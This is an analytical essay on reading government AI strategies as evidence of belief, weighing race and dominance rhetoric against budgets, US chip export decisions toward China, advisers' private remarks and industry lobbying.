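Governments write strategies to influence readers. A minister has reason to sound certain about growth when trying to attract a data-centre company, and afraid of falling behind when asking parliament for money. The government also wants to look dependable to allies and perhaps stronger than it is to rivals, and all these audiences read the same text. Officials may therefore include an alarming sentence to persuade a budget committee, whether or not they are alarmed themselves.

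Drafting by committee makes the wording harder to interpret. Ministries that disagree can usually agree on a word like "leadership", because trade officials take it to mean exports and defence officials take it to mean better weapons. The word is then a compromise, and there may be no shared belief behind it.

Secrecy probably biases the public record, because governments have little reason to hide a training scheme for nurses but good reason to hide a study of how AI might find a rival's submarines. The published texts may therefore make governments look more interested in economic gains than they are, and outsiders can't tell by how much. The problem is worse for China. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive rule changes, while for the United States they also have open hearings.

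Some scholars think that asking about belief misses much of what a strategy does. Bareis and Katzenbach call these texts a hybrid of policy and discourse, because governments also fund the AI futures they describe. Firms and universities respond to the funding, and after some years the country has companies and degree courses that depend on the policy continuing. Similarly, a central banker who announces that a bank is sound helps to keep it sound. Central bankers would say this whether or not they believed it, so depositors learn little about what they think. The comparison is limited, because a confident speech can stop a bank run but cannot make an AI model more capable.

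### Promises with money attached

Some public statements are evidence of what a government believes because they create work or political risk for it. An order that gives an agency thirty days to finish a task takes up officials' time and leaves a record of failure if they miss the deadline. A published target gives auditors and opposition politicians something to check. Governments would rarely accept these burdens for show. Even insincere statements are evidence of a kind, since a minister who talks about a race for effect has judged that voters or legislators believe in one.

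Tran separates official announcements, which establish that somebody has a mandate, from evaluations of a policy in operation, which are evidence of what happened. Readers often confuse the two. By the same reasoning, ethical language in a strategy does not by itself show that the people affected can influence any decision.

Governments do not always spend the money they announce, as two British computing projects show. In autumn 2023 the Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for a shared computing service for AI researchers. Labour shelved both in August 2024, saying the Conservatives had announced the money without budgeting for it. In June 2025 Labour committed up to £750 million to the Edinburgh machine. The episode is still informative, because two rival parties ended up backing nearly the same machine at nearly the same price.

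American defence budgets allow a rougher check. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI urged a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The request more than doubled in three years but was still less than half the level the commission wanted. These figures are requests, and Congress can grant more or less. The department seems to have taken the warnings seriously without treating them as an emergency.

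### Dominance and the sale of chips

Export controls on chips are the best available test of American language about dominance, because advanced chips are what China most obviously lacks.

| Date | What the Trump administration said | What it did about chips |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip weakened to satisfy earlier controls |
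| December 2025 | The country is in a race for "supremacy" | Said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | "Speed wins", in the Pentagon's AI strategy | Replaced a presumption of refusal for the H200 with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" with China are necessary | Limited Chinese use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, then called the existing controls sufficient |

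Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasted the Action Plan's title, *Winning the Race*, with the resumed H20 sales, which had angered national security experts in Washington. The later H200 approvals were far larger. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to firms with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is more than the minimum the European Commission originally planned for its five gigafactories combined, though the approved chips are older and approval does not mean a completed sale. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

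A government that expected the first country with AGI to win for good would hardly have approved those licences, since a mistake would be permanent. Some of Trump's advisers clearly did not expect this. Liu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China serves that goal, so the administration's words and conduct are more consistent than they first appear.

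Trade diplomacy and lobbying also influenced US chip export policy. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the January rule followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Officials did not all agree. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In November 2026 the administration tightened its rules for five countries to stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips in data centres there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules* (2026). A second article, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), describes divisions inside the administration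 over sales abroad. Within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on the older chips were necessary.

The US government may therefore have no single belief about AI. Some officials may fear a decisive Chinese lead while others want market share, and policy may change depending on which group has the President's attention. The word "dominance" suits both groups, which may be why it has lasted.

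China's conduct matches its words better in this case. Xi told officials in April 2025 to concentrate on domestic chips and software. Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200 chip, although Chinese companies are short of computing power. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Because these restrictions hurt Chinese companies, they are much better evidence that the leadership wants self-reliance than another speech would be.

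### Concern about safety, measured in money

The US government spent little on AI safety even when its language on the subject was strongest. In the 2024 budget, Congress gave the new American AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, while the Pentagon's AI request for the same year was 180 times as large. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because some of the defence money also pays for testing and the institute could draw on staff elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The imbalance still fits poorly with an executive order that treated AI evading human control as a national security risk.

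A government's actions can mislead readers about its view of AI as badly as its words can, if the actions were not meant to express that view. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss every federal employee still in their probationary period. According to Rendall and colleagues, this covered the majority of government staff working on AI, including AI safety. The cuts do not show that the administration held safety in contempt, because they applied to recent recruits in every field, and most AI staff were recent recruits.

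Canada built its 2026 strategy around trust but gives its safety institute less than 2.5% of the money. Britain's institute has about an eighth of what ministers have set aside for public computing. But testing models costs much less than buying supercomputers, so there is no reason for the budgets to be equal, and a hundred researchers is a substantial staff for a government office with one job. Legal powers are probably a better measure of concern than money, and the British institute relies largely on companies' cooperation to test their models.

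### What Biden's advisers said in private

Two days before the Biden administration left office, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen described its private views in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). They wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The officials also worried and talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs. But in private they were "unusually blunt" that every decision was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI, and VandeHei and Allen paraphrased them as saying "Nothing else matters".

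Biden's public documents had a different emphasis. His 2023 order was mainly about safety, and his 2024 memorandum combined faster AI adoption with rules on rights. On 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to name the greatest threat to the US. He said China or Russia would be the easy answer but chose the speed of AI instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

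Chip policy supports the private version. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and was still adding controls in its last days. A reader of the 2023 order alone would have underestimated how much the rivalry with China mattered. The rivalry was never a secret, though, and Biden said in his farewell address that America, "not China", must lead the development of AI.

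The Axios account is also weaker evidence than it looks. "Basically" marks a paraphrase, and the officials are anonymous. They were speaking to journalists just before a president who had accused them of stifling AI took over, so they had an audience too. VandeHei and Allen themselves wrote that the race would not have one winner, because other countries would soon match or steal any advance. By June 2025 the *Behind the Curtain* column presented a starker choice, between keeping the American lead and facing "a world dominated by communist China", and attributed that belief to both Trump and Biden. The two columns therefore give different answers on whether Biden's team expected a decisive outcome.

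Liu thinks the idea had influence. She writes that after ChatGPT, key officials grew more worried about AGI, and Washington policy circles took up the notion that whoever got there first would keep a lasting lead. But officials could want to stop China from being first without believing that the first country wins permanently. Sullivan told Axios that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. A year after leaving office, Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, urged the two governments to discuss the dangers while they competed. This advice suggests he did not think being first was all that mattered.

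### Who supplies the story of a race

Some of the language in government documents resembles what technology companies had been telling officials for years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu and two co-authors examine this in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper. It describes technology companies and their allies as power brokers in the "AI race" between the United States and China. Liu's article in Transformer draws on the same research.

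In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". That spring, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

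People also moved between these companies and government. Michael Kratsios, who helped write the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, has advised the chief executive of Palantir. Eric Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission after running Google. These connections help explain why companies' arguments reached official reports so easily, but they do not show that anybody was insincere.

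The story is useful to companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. The story can also discourage regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between nations. An IBM executive at those hearings asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than regulation of the technology itself.

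Some of the vocabulary came from government, however. Trump's order of January 2025 made "dominance" the aim. In March, Google approvingly quoted the order's phrase in its submission on the Action Plan, and Anthropic also endorsed strengthening America's "dominance." Both companies used the word to ask for things they already wanted.

Anthropic used the contest with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position and Trump's to Nvidia's, so the idea of a race cannot by itself explain why a government chose either policy. Lobbying probably did more to keep officials focused on the rivalry than to determine their policy.

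Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy and under that name funded two of the research organisations she credits with shaping Biden's controls. People who warn about AI have interests at stake on every side of this argument.

### Does race talk change policy?

In an early account of the possible harm, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. Even if nobody is racing, the description can make careful debate about safety look like a luxury and persuade a rival to start racing. If a race does start, it rewards developers who cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage cooperation.

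Abiri argues more specifically that the race story weakens regulation. It leads to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up oversight to win. This belief makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating would last, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed is worth more to national security than the risks it creates. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so any lead gained through looser rules would probably not last long.

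The shrinking gap is a good argument against deregulating to gain an ordinary commercial advantage. It would not persuade someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because on that theory even a small lead becomes decisive after the threshold. Abiri replies that racing to build systems nobody can control is the worst possible reason to remove controls.

He sees a similar pattern in China, where the government dropped blanket licensing from its July 2023 rules on generative AI. Officials kept strict content rules, security assessments and compulsory registration of algorithms, so the relaxation was partial. China also wanted economic growth that year, which could have led to the same change without any race.

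American legislation gives mixed evidence on whether the argument about racing China persuades officials. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that required safety tests for powerful models paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to limit state regulation by executive order. The race argument seems to work best on officials who already dislike regulation and has not reliably persuaded others.

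Its effect abroad may be larger. Liu reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but the effect is plausible, since officials in any country find it hard to recommend restraint while a rival publicly promises to win. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, think the framing's power to fulfil itself matters more than its accuracy.

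The "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but his administration went on to order a force that eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the air force, its contractors and their supporters in Congress all had reasons to continue. Bareis and Katzenbach expect national AI strategies to produce this kind of lock-in.

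### A rivalry that exists anyway

The best reply to these critics is that the United States and China would compete over AI whatever anyone called it. They were rivals before ChatGPT, both armed forces are buying AI for targeting and command, and each government controls something the other needs. A politician who never used the word "race" would still have to decide whether to sell China the H200. Similarly, the missile gap did not exist, but the Soviet Union did have nuclear weapons aimed at American cities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept part of this argument, writing that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy".

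Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which China responds to increasingly aggressive US restrictions on its AI development by looking for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Actions drive this cycle more than words do, so changing the wording of a national strategy would not stop it while the restrictions remained in place.

This reply answers anyone who thinks the contest is only a story. It does not justify describing the contest as one that somebody will win for good, which is the part of the story that most influences how much risk a government will accept. Officials who expect to still be competing in twenty years have a reason to agree with the other side on how to report accidents, because they will have to deal with it again. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications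 link, though each still regarded the other as its main enemy.
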